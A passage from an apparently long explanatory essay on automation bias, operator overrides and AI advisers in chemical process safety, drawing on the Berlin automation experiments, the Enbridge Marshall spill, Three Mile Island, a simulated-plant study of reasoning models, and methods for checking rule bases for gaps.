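| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 of the 11 |

The rates differ too much to give a typical figure. In the second 2012 experiment, half the students had already seen the aid fail once, and only two of those 44 followed the false diagnosis. Nine of the other 44 did (about 20%). All the students in that experiment also had an extra day of practice and had to pass a skills test first, which may help explain why even the 20% is well below the earlier results. In each experiment, some people followed wrong advice after a complete check, so even if a log records that an operator opened the second thermometer's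 reading, the operator may not have noticed the temperature.

### Better on average, worse when the aid is wrong

In the first 2012 experiment, students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They diagnosed about 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for the group without the aid. Including the false diagnosis, their accuracy was still about 98% over 19 faults.

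By this measure, the aid would do more harm than good only if it were wrong on more than about one fault in five. Above that rate, people who are right every time the aid is right and 57% of the time when it is wrong would be less than 91% accurate. The hypothetical reactor's rule was wrong about 5% of the time with the old catalyst and 34% of the time with the new one, so the change would have made a helpful aid harmful. This is a rough comparison, because people would probably check more carefully if the aid failed that often. It also counts every mistake equally, although replacing a good sensor does far less harm than feeding a runaway reaction.

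An aid can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice in another process-control simulation. Two groups worked through several trials with an aid that gave correct advice. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and the other none. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

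An operator who gets no advice still has to make a diagnosis, whereas one who gets wrong advice already has an answer and has to find a reason to reject it. A tool is therefore safer if it displays "no advice available" when conditions have changed than if it keeps using its old rule. Operators would be slower at first, but they would know that they had to make the diagnosis themselves. The message has to be visible, because if a tool that usually reports hazards goes quiet, the operator may assume there are none.

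### Whether the results apply to current AI

The Berlin aid gave a short diagnosis from a small set of possible faults, while a language model can also explain its diagnosis fluently, refer to a procedure and answer follow-up questions. An explanation could expose a mistake, for example by revealing that the model had relied on the manual for the old catalyst. It could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, since an explanation can be coherent even when the diagnosis is wrong. The older experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and their percentages aren't error rates for modern assistants.

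Experiments with an AI adviser in the control room of a simulated formaldehyde plant are closer to the hypothetical reactor. The adviser improved operators' performance but reduced their situation awareness, which is their grasp of what the process is doing and where it is heading. An operator who follows good instructions can handle an upset without knowing the temperature or whether it is rising or falling, but then has little to check the instructions against when they are wrong. A site that judged its adviser only by how quickly operators dealt with upsets would not detect this loss of awareness.

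*Transparent systems, opaque results*, which is more recent than the Berlin studies, addresses another weakness of the older experiments. Its participants receive automated advice on how to avoid another ship. The researchers made the advice wrong more often on harder problems because they consider this pattern highly plausible for real systems. If they are right, operators will find advice easiest to check when it is least likely to be wrong. In the catalyst example, a familiar sensor fault is easy to confirm, but the first signs of an unfamiliar reaction are hard for both the software and the operator to interpret.

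### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who detects the error still has to run the plant. Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Automation can take over normal operation and leave people with the rare, difficult abnormal conditions.

To test for a loss of skill, Manzey and colleagues took the aid away after two hours. Students who had carried out the repairs and adjustments themselves kept oxygen within limits better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done this for them did slightly worse than at the start. No group became worse at diagnosis, perhaps because most students had kept practising by checking the aid's diagnoses.

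The loss was small, but it took only two hours, and the researchers warn that their results may understate the effect of months or years. The pattern suggests people lose practice in whatever the automation does for them. A tool that only advises should therefore leave operators' ability to handle valves largely intact. Their ability to diagnose a fault without help is more at risk, particularly if they stop checking the tool. A site whose drills test only manual control could easily overlook this.

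### Are students like plant operators?

The participants were students with a few hours of training and no real plant to damage. Operators may notice wrong advice more often, because they know their process far better and have a strong personal interest in keeping the vessel intact. But the students knew that researchers were studying them and had just heard a warning that the aid could be wrong. Operators who have seen a tool work for three years may be less alert than these students were after an afternoon.

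Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on different parts of an aircraft. Accurate automated advice improved the pilots' decisions, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the ice. In the Berlin results, by contrast, the students were about equally likely to follow the diagnosis whatever else the aid did.

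The finding about teams matters because many plants rely on a second person's agreement as a safeguard. If both people read the same message before they discuss it, the second person may add little. The same is true of a hazard study in which six engineers start from one AI-generated list.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a nuclear control-room simulation with trained professionals, in which Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) compared manual test procedures with three degrees of computer assistance. They found that more automation did not impair the crews' response to a failure and that it improved situation awareness on their measure. The "lumberjack" model, which its supporters base on a review of 18 studies, holds that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that this model has little to offer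 designers of complex systems.

In 2020, several of those supporters, including Wickens and Onnasch, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, while the computer assistance kept working. It is therefore unsurprising that the assistance did not make the crews worse at handling the failure. In the situation-awareness test, the crews had to say which measurements were important, but a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference.

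These critics were defending their own model, but their point about the valve is persuasive. The experiment doesn't show whether professionals notice wrong advice, because the professionals in it never received any. Wickens and colleagues also accept that their 18 studies included few real operators in complex settings, and they call the model's use in such settings an open question. It is therefore reasonable to expect professionals to follow wrong advice sometimes, but there is no good basis for saying how often they would in a chemical plant. HSE, whose survey respondents worried about over-reliance, is researching people's reliance on AI.

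### Practice with a tool that fails

All the students in the Berlin experiments heard that the aid could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. Instructing operators in a manual to "verify AI output" is therefore weak protection. The EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to remain aware of automation bias will achieve little if sites meet it only by mentioning the bias in a training course.

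The two errors against nine in the second 2012 experiment suggest that seeing the aid fail had a much larger effect. Among students in that experiment's longer session, those who had received an early false diagnosis checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The first group's trust recovered slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed at the higher level.

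The review had concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students still followed the second false diagnosis. It lasted only a few hours, so it doesn't show whether a failure still makes operators careful months later.

Practice also has to include the kind of failure that operators will face. In the 2008 experiment, half the students trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the other half only heard that failures could occur. In the test, 18% of the students who had trained with the faulty aid overlooked the first fault it failed to report, compared with 80% of the others. They had learned to watch the plant when the aid reported nothing. But the two groups followed the false diagnosis almost equally often.

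Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch the plant more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn which function of a tool is unreliable and continue to trust the others. This is sensible if only one function is faulty, but a crew trained on missed alarms has had no practice with a false "sensor drift" message, so a training programme needs to include both kinds of error.

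People can also learn this from a single real failure. Among the students without the special practice, 80% overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but only 22% overlooked the second. In a plant, the first failure may cause an accident, so it is better for operators to have this experience on a simulator.

A site can use surprise drills to test whether its training works, but it needs many of them. Suppose the hypothetical site counts on its operators to cut the risk of a runaway tenfold, which means they can miss no more than one real rise in ten. The site would need 29 drills without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below one in ten, because operators who missed exactly one in ten would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that many without a mistake. Few sites will manage that, and after the first few drills the operators will be expecting a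 trick. The two errors among 44 students don't meet this standard either, since the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

### What the screen can do

Showing the evidence beside the advice is an obvious improvement, and shorter checks also help. In the first 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip those adjustments. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, also cites an experiment with an imperfect air traffic control aid in which there were benefits from transparency, meaning a display of how the software reached its advice.

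But the students who looked at the readings and missed the conflict already had the evidence on their screens. A row of extra numbers wouldn't make the conflict any clearer. Showing what each reading should be if the diagnosis were correct would probably work better. The hypothetical reactor's screen could display: "If the sensor is drifting, cooling water should leave 5°C warmer than it entered. It is leaving 8°C warmer." The operator would no longer have to remember the normal value or work out what follows from the diagnosis. The Berlin experiments didn't test a display like this, and it would work only if somebody had identified the right comparison beforehand.

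Another option is for the software to show its confidence. Wickens and colleagues recommend that a decision aid indicate when it is less certain, so that people know when to check more carefully. This is useful if the software's confidence falls when its accuracy does. It may not fall when the software has a knowledge gap. For example, a probabilistic model with outdated counts would still show 95% confidence. That number would seem to support the wrong decision, so the operator might check less than if no number were shown. A warning that the catalyst has changed since anyone last reviewed the rule would be more useful than the percentage.

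### Asking the operator first, and leaving time to think

A site can also require operators to give their own judgement before they see the tool's. The Berlin results are a good argument for this, because 13 of 14 students without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly. If the students with an aid had committed to a diagnosis first, most would probably have found that they disagreed with the aid and had a reason to check the readings again, although some might still have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

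Typing a diagnosis would delay fast advice and use up some of the hypothetical reactor's eight minutes. An operator who stops the feed first can make the comparison afterwards. The delay hardly matters for slow advice. An engineer can spend ten minutes writing down an inspection interval and the reasons for it before opening the software's recommendation. If the engineer has written two years and the software recommends four, the disagreement is recorded and somebody has to resolve it.

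All these checks take attention, and the review links complacency to having several tasks at once. An aid reduces workload when it is right, but a company may then use the spare time to give each operator more equipment to watch. If the operator of one reactor takes on three more because the tool diagnoses faults, the operator loses the time needed to check the tool. A site should therefore base its workload limit on the hardest case it expects one operator to handle, such as wrong advice about a real temperature rise on one reactor while another is starting up.

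## When the override is the mistake

The operator who stopped the hypothetical reactor's feed was right and the software was wrong. In two well-documented accidents, however, the equipment gave a correct warning or took the correct action, and trained people explained the warning away or undid the action. One system was software that compared the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it, and the other was a set of circuits that started emergency pumps when pressure fell. Neither was AI in today's sense, so the accidents are evidence about how people overrule a machine, not about how often AI will be right.

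### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The Canadian company Enbridge ran a crude-oil pipeline across Michigan from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, the pipe tore open in a wetland near Marshall. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), three alarms reached the operator's screen almost at once. Within about five minutes, the leak-detection software also raised a severe alarm because a large volume of oil was unaccounted for.

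The analyst responsible for that software attributed the alarm to column separation, a vapour bubble in the pipe that can produce much the same readings as a leak. The alarm then cleared, as leak alarms on this system did after any shutdown, because the oil had stopped flowing. The operators took this as a sign that the problem was over, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

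The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The new operator said nobody had told him about the evening's alarms. Leak alarms came back within eight minutes. Enbridge's procedure gave operators ten minutes to close the supposed bubble before shutting down. A shift lead used an unapproved draft that allowed longer, and the operators pumped for an hour. Oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had come out at the far end. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

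The analyst said the alarms were false because the software was unreliable during column separation. But the alarms were much of the evidence for column separation, so the argument was circular. The supervisor on call accepted it and approved a second start, which lasted half an hour. "Something about this feels wrong," the operator said as he shut the line down again. A regional manager had already agreed to a third start when a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break a minute later.

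The NTSB estimated the spill at 843,444 gallons, of which the two restarts contributed 81%. The cleanup cost more than $767 million. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, but nobody died.

The first diagnosis was understandable because column separation was common during startups and shutdowns, and few of the staff had ever experienced a rupture. But the land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation unlikely, and leak alarms on this line were rare. Nobody checked the elevation or the alarm history before settling on an explanation. Enbridge's procedure also called for an immediate shutdown after three or more signs of a leak.

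The restarts are harder to defend, because they tested the diagnosis and it failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 such alarms means a rupture, and that an hour of pumping fails to restore pressure in every rupture but in only 1 in 50 cases of column separation. If pressure has not returned after that hour, the chance of a rupture is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%. Even someone who began by thinking a rupture very unlikely should have refused the second start, since waiting for someone to walk the line would have done much less harm than pumping into a rupture. The next shift lead asked whether to send someone, but the regional manager thought it unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a leak. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the evening before, but nobody had passed the calls on to Enbridge.

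### Three Mile Island

The override at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was more direct, because the automatic system had already acted. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped and the reactor shut itself down. Its fuel still needed water because fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. When the pressure fell far enough, emergency pumps started automatically and added fresh water.

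Within five minutes of the start of the accident, the operators shut down one of these pumps and cut back the flow from the other. They had seen the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the pressure steady by holding a cushion of steam above the water. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water.

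The system had too little water. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser. No instrument showed the water level over the fuel. To make matters worse, a panel light went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators therefore had a reasonable basis for their first interpretation, given what they had learned and what the panel displayed.

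Contrary evidence was available, though. Pressure was falling while the level rose, which doesn't happen in an overfilled system. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked slightly for weeks, so the operators had a familiar, harmless explanation for that too. More than two hours passed before they closed the backup valve, which stopped the loss of water. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

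About half of the core melted, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, but the melting didn't breach the containment building. The US Department of Energy puts the average dose to the roughly two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with a natural background of 100 to 125 millirem a year. The NRC says the radioactive releases had no detectable health effects, though later studies disagree on whether cancer rates rose nearby. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

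### Should a person have the last word?

The usual argument for giving humans final authority has four premises: people know things about the situation that the system doesn't, they can tell when the system is wrong, they have time to act, and somebody has to be responsible for the decision, which software cannot be.

In the hypothetical reactor, context was useful because somebody on site knew about the new catalyst and the rules did not include it. But context can also support a mistake. The staff in Edmonton knew that a pumping station was out of service, that its closed valves had disrupted the leak-detection software and that oil had drained from the line. All of this was true and relevant, but it made a false explanation more convincing. What people know also gets lost between shifts, while software can keep the whole alarm history.

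An operator with final authority has to accept the system's correct advice as well as reject its errors. The more accurate the system, the smaller the share of correct advice the operator can reject before overrides do more harm than good. In the first of the two Berlin experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, 57% of the students with an aid rejected its false diagnosis. If operators do as well with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, and every error is equally harmful, their overrides correct about 2.9% of all the advice (0.05 × 0.57). They then introduce more errors than they remove if they also reject more than about 3% of the correct advice. With a tool that is wrong 34% of the time, they could reject up to 29% of the correct advice and still break even.

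Much of the argument for human override still holds because a needless stop usually does far less harm than an accident. Operators can therefore be quite unselective about stopping. At Marshall, people kept pumping despite a warning, and at Three Mile Island they reduced a protection. Both overrides increased the danger. These accidents are a strong reason to restrict overrides of that kind, but only a weak reason to restrict an operator's freedom to stop.

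Requiring a second person's agreement wouldn't have been enough at Marshall, however. Shift leads, a supervisor and a regional manager all agreed to a restart at some point. The NTSB found that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although his job was only to judge whether the alarm was valid. A second approver needs separate evidence, such as a report from someone at the pipe.

The hypothetical reactor allows eight minutes, which may be too little time for a person. Enbridge's staff had 17 hours, but the extra time helped them little because they spent most of it acting on the same diagnosis. Extra time helps when people use it to look for evidence that their diagnosis is wrong.

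The premise about responsibility is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Someone can be responsible for a system's design, testing and limits without approving each thing it does. For example, an automatic trip cuts the feed without anyone's approval, and the company that installed it is still answerable for whether it works.

### A simulated plant with no operator

If people sometimes lack context, reject good advice and waste time, perhaps software should handle upsets itself. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, August 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this view. In the study, a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, controlled a simulated chemical plant during upsets. The model had no special training for the task, and no person approved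 its actions.

The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a real plant. Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios and ran each with three patterns of measurement noise, for 39 situations in total. In 15 of them, a disturbance would push the plant to an automatic trip unless something intervened. Another 15 needed no intervention, and nine involved a change of product grade that the basic controls couldn't follow. A run succeeded if the plant operated for 48 hours within all the hard limits.

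The basic control loops alone failed in 15 of the 39, and all 15 failures were trips. The plant stayed within limits in all 39 when Claude Sonnet 5 at its high-effort setting ran above those loops, and also when DeepSeek V4 Flash did, at a cost of about seven US cents a run. Sonnet 5 at low effort failed once, and a third model, GLM-5.2, failed twice.

The model could change nine target values within set ranges, switch on two protective control schemes that engineers had already designed, start one of four approved procedures (such as halving production), order a shutdown, or do nothing. It could not move a valve. A separate program checked every proposal against fixed limits and tested some of them in a simulation first. Sonnet 5 at high effort still succeeded in all 39 when Alhazmi removed these checks, so its results didn't depend on them.

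Together with the two accidents, this is a serious case against giving humans final authority. The model received a fresh summary of the plant at each decision, including trends and the time left before each limit. It could test an action in simulation before taking it. Alhazmi also found that the model named the true cause in all 15 dangerous upsets, the step at which the staff at both Marshall and Three Mile Island failed.

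But conventional control also scored 39 out of 39 when the two protective schemes were switched on from the start. So did a fixed table of rules that used the same summary and permitted actions, although it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous upsets. The plant could therefore be kept running without a reasoning model. The scoring of the model's diagnoses was also lenient, because it counted a run as correct if any of the successive diagnoses was right, and the final diagnoses were less accurate.

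The study's definition of failure, which includes both trips and orderly shutdowns, matters even more. This definition makes sense for a company that loses production, and Alhazmi points out that accidents concentrate in startups and shutdowns. But the safety system is also designed to trip. The 15 failures under the basic controls were expensive stops rather than explosions, and the study doesn't measure how well a model prevents an explosion when the trip fails.

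Fifteen successes in 15 dangerous situations are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence. That figure treats all 15 as independent tests, but they are five scenarios with three versions each. Showing a tenfold reduction in risk would take 29 faultless tests.

In one of the three failures, Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a problem with the mix of raw materials as a sticking valve and kept making corrections until the plant tripped. The other two involved GLM-5.2. In one, it diagnosed an upset correctly, then switched to a wrong diagnosis and acted on a fault that didn't exist. In the other, it intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself. Across all configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention, but only this run ended in harm. Every action that led to the three trips had passed the automatic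 checks, because each was acceptable alone and the harm came from the sequence.

Alhazmi works for SABIC, the Saudi petrochemical company, and reports no funding for the study and no competing interests. The affiliation is a reason to want an independent repeat, which the published code should make easier. But a repeat in simulation can't show how a model would cope with a real plant that differs from its design drawings. The study also added no artificial sensor or valve faults, so it didn't test anything like the misleading light at Three Mile Island. It gives a good reason to take such systems seriously, but it didn't compare the model with human operators, so it provides no evidence that such systems would do better than a competent crew.

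### Barriers that don't depend on trust

Engineers in functional safety, the discipline concerned with whether protective equipment works correctly when needed, would say that neither the operator nor the AI should be the last safeguard. A separate system should bring the plant to a safe state if either makes a wrong decision. Deciding which to trust is then less urgent, because a mistake by either one is survivable.

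For the hypothetical reactor, that system is the high-temperature trip, which doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis. Its designers can test it far more thoroughly than they could test an adviser, because it has one simple function.

The trip gives much less protection if it shares sensors with the AI. Suppose the operator and the AI together mishandle one dangerous rise in ten, and the trip fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.1% of rises. Now suppose the trip and the AI share a thermometer, and its false readings defeat both layers in another 0.5% of rises. The total is then about 0.6%, six times the rate for independent failures. A site that connects a new AI tool to the trip's sensors to save money could create this risk without changing the trip.

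Three Mile Island complicates the engineers' answer, because the plant's automatic protection, its emergency pumps, worked until operators turned it down. A barrier that a mistaken operator can remove is not independent of the operator's mistake. The containment building was independent of that mistake, and it held. After the accident, the US regulator told plants of this design to keep the emergency pumps running until measurements showed the water was safely below its boiling point. Operators could still reduce the flow, but no longer on the basis of the pressuriser level that had misled them.

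Marshall had no equivalent. Leak alarms alerted people, but nothing prevented a restart while the cause was unresolved. The control system could, for example, have blocked the pumps until the idle line held pressure. Keeping a stationary line shut would not have risked the damaging pressure surge that can occur when a valve closes suddenly on moving oil.

Independent barriers don't remove the need for good decisions, because an automatic trip can't correct an inspection interval that is two years too long. For advice on slower decisions like this, the closest substitute for an independent barrier is a second assessment by someone who hasn't seen the first and uses different data.

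Alhazmi accepts the engineers' principle. The reasoning model acts before the safety instrumented system and leaves it in place, and Alhazmi does not claim that the model meets a recognised level of safety integrity. The disagreement is therefore about who should handle an upset in the minutes or hours before a trip. That depends on reliability and cost, and evidence could settle it plant by plant.

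### Standards for AI in safety functions

Whether AI could work inside the trip itself is a separate question, and the standards are unfinished. IEC 61508 is the general standard on which the process industry's IEC 61511 builds. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety integrity levels.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, classifies AI by its use, from making decisions within a safety function to having no possible effect on one. An intermediate category covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly. An AI adviser on the hypothetical reactor would probably belong there, because each time an operator follows its advice to keep feeding during a real temperature rise, the trip has to act.

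The report also sorts AI technology into three groups by how far engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for the first group. The second needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and for the third nobody yet knows of adequate methods. A small model with a few inputs might fall into the second group. A large language model that interprets free text would be very difficult to place in any group but the third.

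A technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. The follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them, but its committee was still drafting it in 2025. Even once published, it will be provisional, because ISO and IEC issue technical specifications when a subject isn't ready for a full standard. This fits with what Markussen and colleagues expect, which is that AI will stay out of dedicated safety functions for now.

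### Who takes the blame

An operator's right to override can do more to protect a company from blame than to protect the plant from accidents. If the hypothetical operator had followed the advice in November and the vessel had burst, the supplier could have said that the tool only advised, and the site could have said that its procedures let any operator stop the feed. Both statements would be true, and they would leave the blame with a person who had eight minutes to act while the screen recommended the wrong action. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

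Penalizing mistaken overrides more harshly than mistaken reliance on the tool can make operators less safe as well as being unfair to them. An operator who wrongly overrides the tool can't point to its recommendation as an excuse, as one who wrongly followed it could. If operators also expect a harsher penalty for a mistaken override, they have a good reason to follow advice they doubt.

One reply is that a right of override should always carry blame, since a person who can stop an accident and doesn't is partly responsible. This holds when the person really could have stopped it. Accountability can be based on the authority, time and information each person actually had, so that a right that exists only on paper shifts very little blame to the person who holds it.

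Marshall is a useful test of this, because on paper the operators did have final authority to stop the flow, without fear of repercussions. The night operator said during both starts that he suspected a leak, but during the first he kept pumping until a shift lead told him to shut the line down. He didn't have the history of the evening's alarms, and people senior to him decided on the second start. The on-call supervisor had the authority to refuse and enough time to ask questions, but the NTSB found that he didn't have the technical knowledge to challenge the analyst. Enbridge was responsible for that gap. It didn't train its control-room staff as teams, and it required operators to requalify every three years but not analysts, shift leads or supervisors. Its ten-minute limit followed a 1991 accident, and staff had since become used to exceeding it.

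By this reasoning, most of the responsibility lies with the company, but some lies with the people who knew about the limit and chose to exceed it. The official response also focused on the company. The US pipeline regulator proposed a record $3.7 million fine and 24 enforcement actions against Enbridge, as Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB: Operator failures, weak regulations to blame for Enbridge spill* reports, and the investigators called the spill an "organizational accident".

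The information that the Three Mile Island operators needed existed before the accident. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but no warning about it reached the crew in Pennsylvania. The crew had the authority to leave the pumps running. The manufacturer and the regulator had both investigated the Ohio incident and had more than a year to explain to other plants why operators should do so.

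## What counts as a gap in rules or knowledge

Like the warning after Davis-Besse, news of the hypothetical reactor's change of catalyst never reached where it was needed, in this case the advisory system's knowledge base. The knowledge base is the rules, facts, documents and plant data available to the system. A knowledge gap is a rule, condition or fact that the correct advice required and the knowledge base lacked or held wrongly. Every knowledge base leaves out nearly everything about a plant, so an omission counts as a gap only if some advice depends on it. A gap doesn't imply blame. The gap would have been the same if nobody had known how the new catalyst behaved, though it would be harder to fault the site.

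### Five kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a missing rule. A storage tank's rules might cover a rising level and a falling level, but not a reading that stays frozen while a pump is filling the tank. The software then gives no advice or, worse, uses a default such as "continue normal operation". *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) notes that plants still rely heavily on operators to recover from faults, especially those the predefined control logic doesn't cover.

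A rule is too broad if it gives good advice in most of the situations it covers but bad advice in the rest. The rule "If gas is detected in the compressor building, start the ventilation fans" is sensible for a small leak, but in a fire the fans supply fresh air to the flames.

Two rules conflict when they apply at once and recommend incompatible actions. One rule might call for venting a high-pressure column to the flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas, while another forbids venting whenever the flare is overloaded. Each rule is reasonable alone, but if the column is at high pressure while the flare is overloaded, the advice may depend on which rule comes first in the file.

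An out-of-date rule was right when somebody wrote it. For example, a refinery may have set its inspection intervals for low-sulphur crude oil but now process a more corrosive kind. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) list outdated procedures in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* among the problems that have required plants to redesign their instructions. Bhat, Akcay and Martagan (2026) observe in *LLM-Assisted Diagnostics for Simulation–Reality Discrepancies in Manufacturing Systems* that simulation models used for factory decisions also lose accuracy as operations change, and that finding out why still depends mostly on experts working by hand.

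The last kind of gap is a missing or wrong fact about the plant. In one scenario that Mietkiewicz and colleagues simulated, a tank loses its main supply of the nitrogen that maintains its pressure. The operator has to switch to a backup supply, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so the pressure doesn't fall too fast. If a knowledge base included the backup but not its slow start, the software could recommend the switch without recommending the reduction in pump power.

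A gap can be of more than one kind. The hypothetical reactor's rule has been out of date since March, and it is also too broad, because it covers both catalysts but suits only one. Recognizing the first problem helps identify who should have reviewed the rule when the catalyst changed, and recognizing the second helps identify the condition the rule lacks.

### Faults that look like gaps

Suppose the screen recommends feeding the hypothetical reactor while a real runaway begins. A knowledge gap is only one possible explanation.

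If the coolant meter is stuck at its normal reading after the pump has failed, the fault is a bad sensor, because the rules would have recommended stopping if they had received the true flow. If the meter works but the program uses a flow reading from ten minutes ago, the fault is a software defect. If the program correctly recommends stopping but the screen shows that message beside the wrong reactor, the fault is a misleading display, like the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. The advice may even have been correct and clearly displayed, but a hurried operator might have read only the first two words of "continue feeding only if the second thermometer is steady".

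To distinguish a gap in rules or knowledge from other faults, an engineer can apply the written rules by hand to the plant's true condition at the time. If the rules lead to the wrong advice, there is a gap. If they lead to the right advice, the engineer compares the true condition with the recorded inputs, the hand-worked answer with the software's output, the output with what the screen showed, and the screen with what the operator understood. The first mismatch shows where one fault occurred, but there may be others at later steps.

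A bad sensor and a gap can also occur together. The stuck coolant meter would have been easy to detect if a rule had compared its reading with the pump's electric current. If an investigator only replaced the meter, the system would be just as likely to miss the same fault again.

### Checking a set of rules

Programs that search for gaps have existed for more than forty years. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described one for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments.

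Their program put together all the rules that decided the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. It listed every condition those rules mentioned and made a table of every possible combination of values. It then looked for four problems:

- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
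- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers it.
- **Missing rule:** a combination has no rule.

The later book chapter *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* gives an example using rules for the dose of a drug called cytoxan. The dose depended on whether blood counts were normal, whether this was the first treatment cycle, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. The program found one conflict, one redundant pair and two combinations with no rule. Two other rules gave different doses for the same patient but did not conflict, because one was a default that applied only when the ordinary rules failed.

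Of the three kinds of inconsistency, only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules may do no harm until somebody revises one and forgets the other. An empty row may describe a patient who can't exist, such as a pregnant man, so an expert has to decide which rows matter. Suwa and colleagues report that their program suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. They don't say how many, and they built the program themselves, so their report shows that the method can find gaps, but not what share of them.

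Engineers at Lockheed later built a more general checker called CHECK. According to *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, CHECK also detected circular rules, where A depends on B and B depends on A, and clauses that led nowhere. Another Lockheed project, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, added checks that used the meaning of the terms as well as the logic.

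### The reactor's rules pass the check

The hypothetical reactor's rules use two yes-or-no conditions, so there are four combinations. The last two columns of the table give an assessment of the advice for each catalyst.

| Temperature rising fast? | Coolant flow normal? | Advice | With the original catalyst | With the new catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suspect a drifting sensor, continue feeding | Acceptable | **Wrong** |
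| Yes | No | Stop the feed, restore the coolant | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No | Yes | Continue feeding | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No | No | Pause the feed, check the coolant supply | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The "Acceptable" rating in the top row is lenient because it assumes the automatic trip will work as a backup. A checking program uses only the first three columns. It finds exactly one rule for each combination and no conflicts, so the rules pass. Adding the catalyst as a third condition makes eight combinations, and the advice is wrong in one of them.

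The rules would pass even if somebody added the catalyst to the program's table. A rule that doesn't mention the catalyst applies to both catalysts, so all eight combinations would still have advice. The extra column would help only because a chemist reading the table might notice the row with the new catalyst and object to its advice.

Without that column, the chemist has nothing to object to. The program builds its table from conditions already in the rules, so it can find a missing combination of those conditions but not a condition nobody wrote down. An older Stanford program, TEIRESIAS, went a little further by comparing each new rule with existing rules on the same subject and suggesting conditions the new one lacked. This could have worked for the reactor if other rules had mentioned the catalyst, but a plant that had only ever used one catalyst would have had no reason to mention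 it in its rules.

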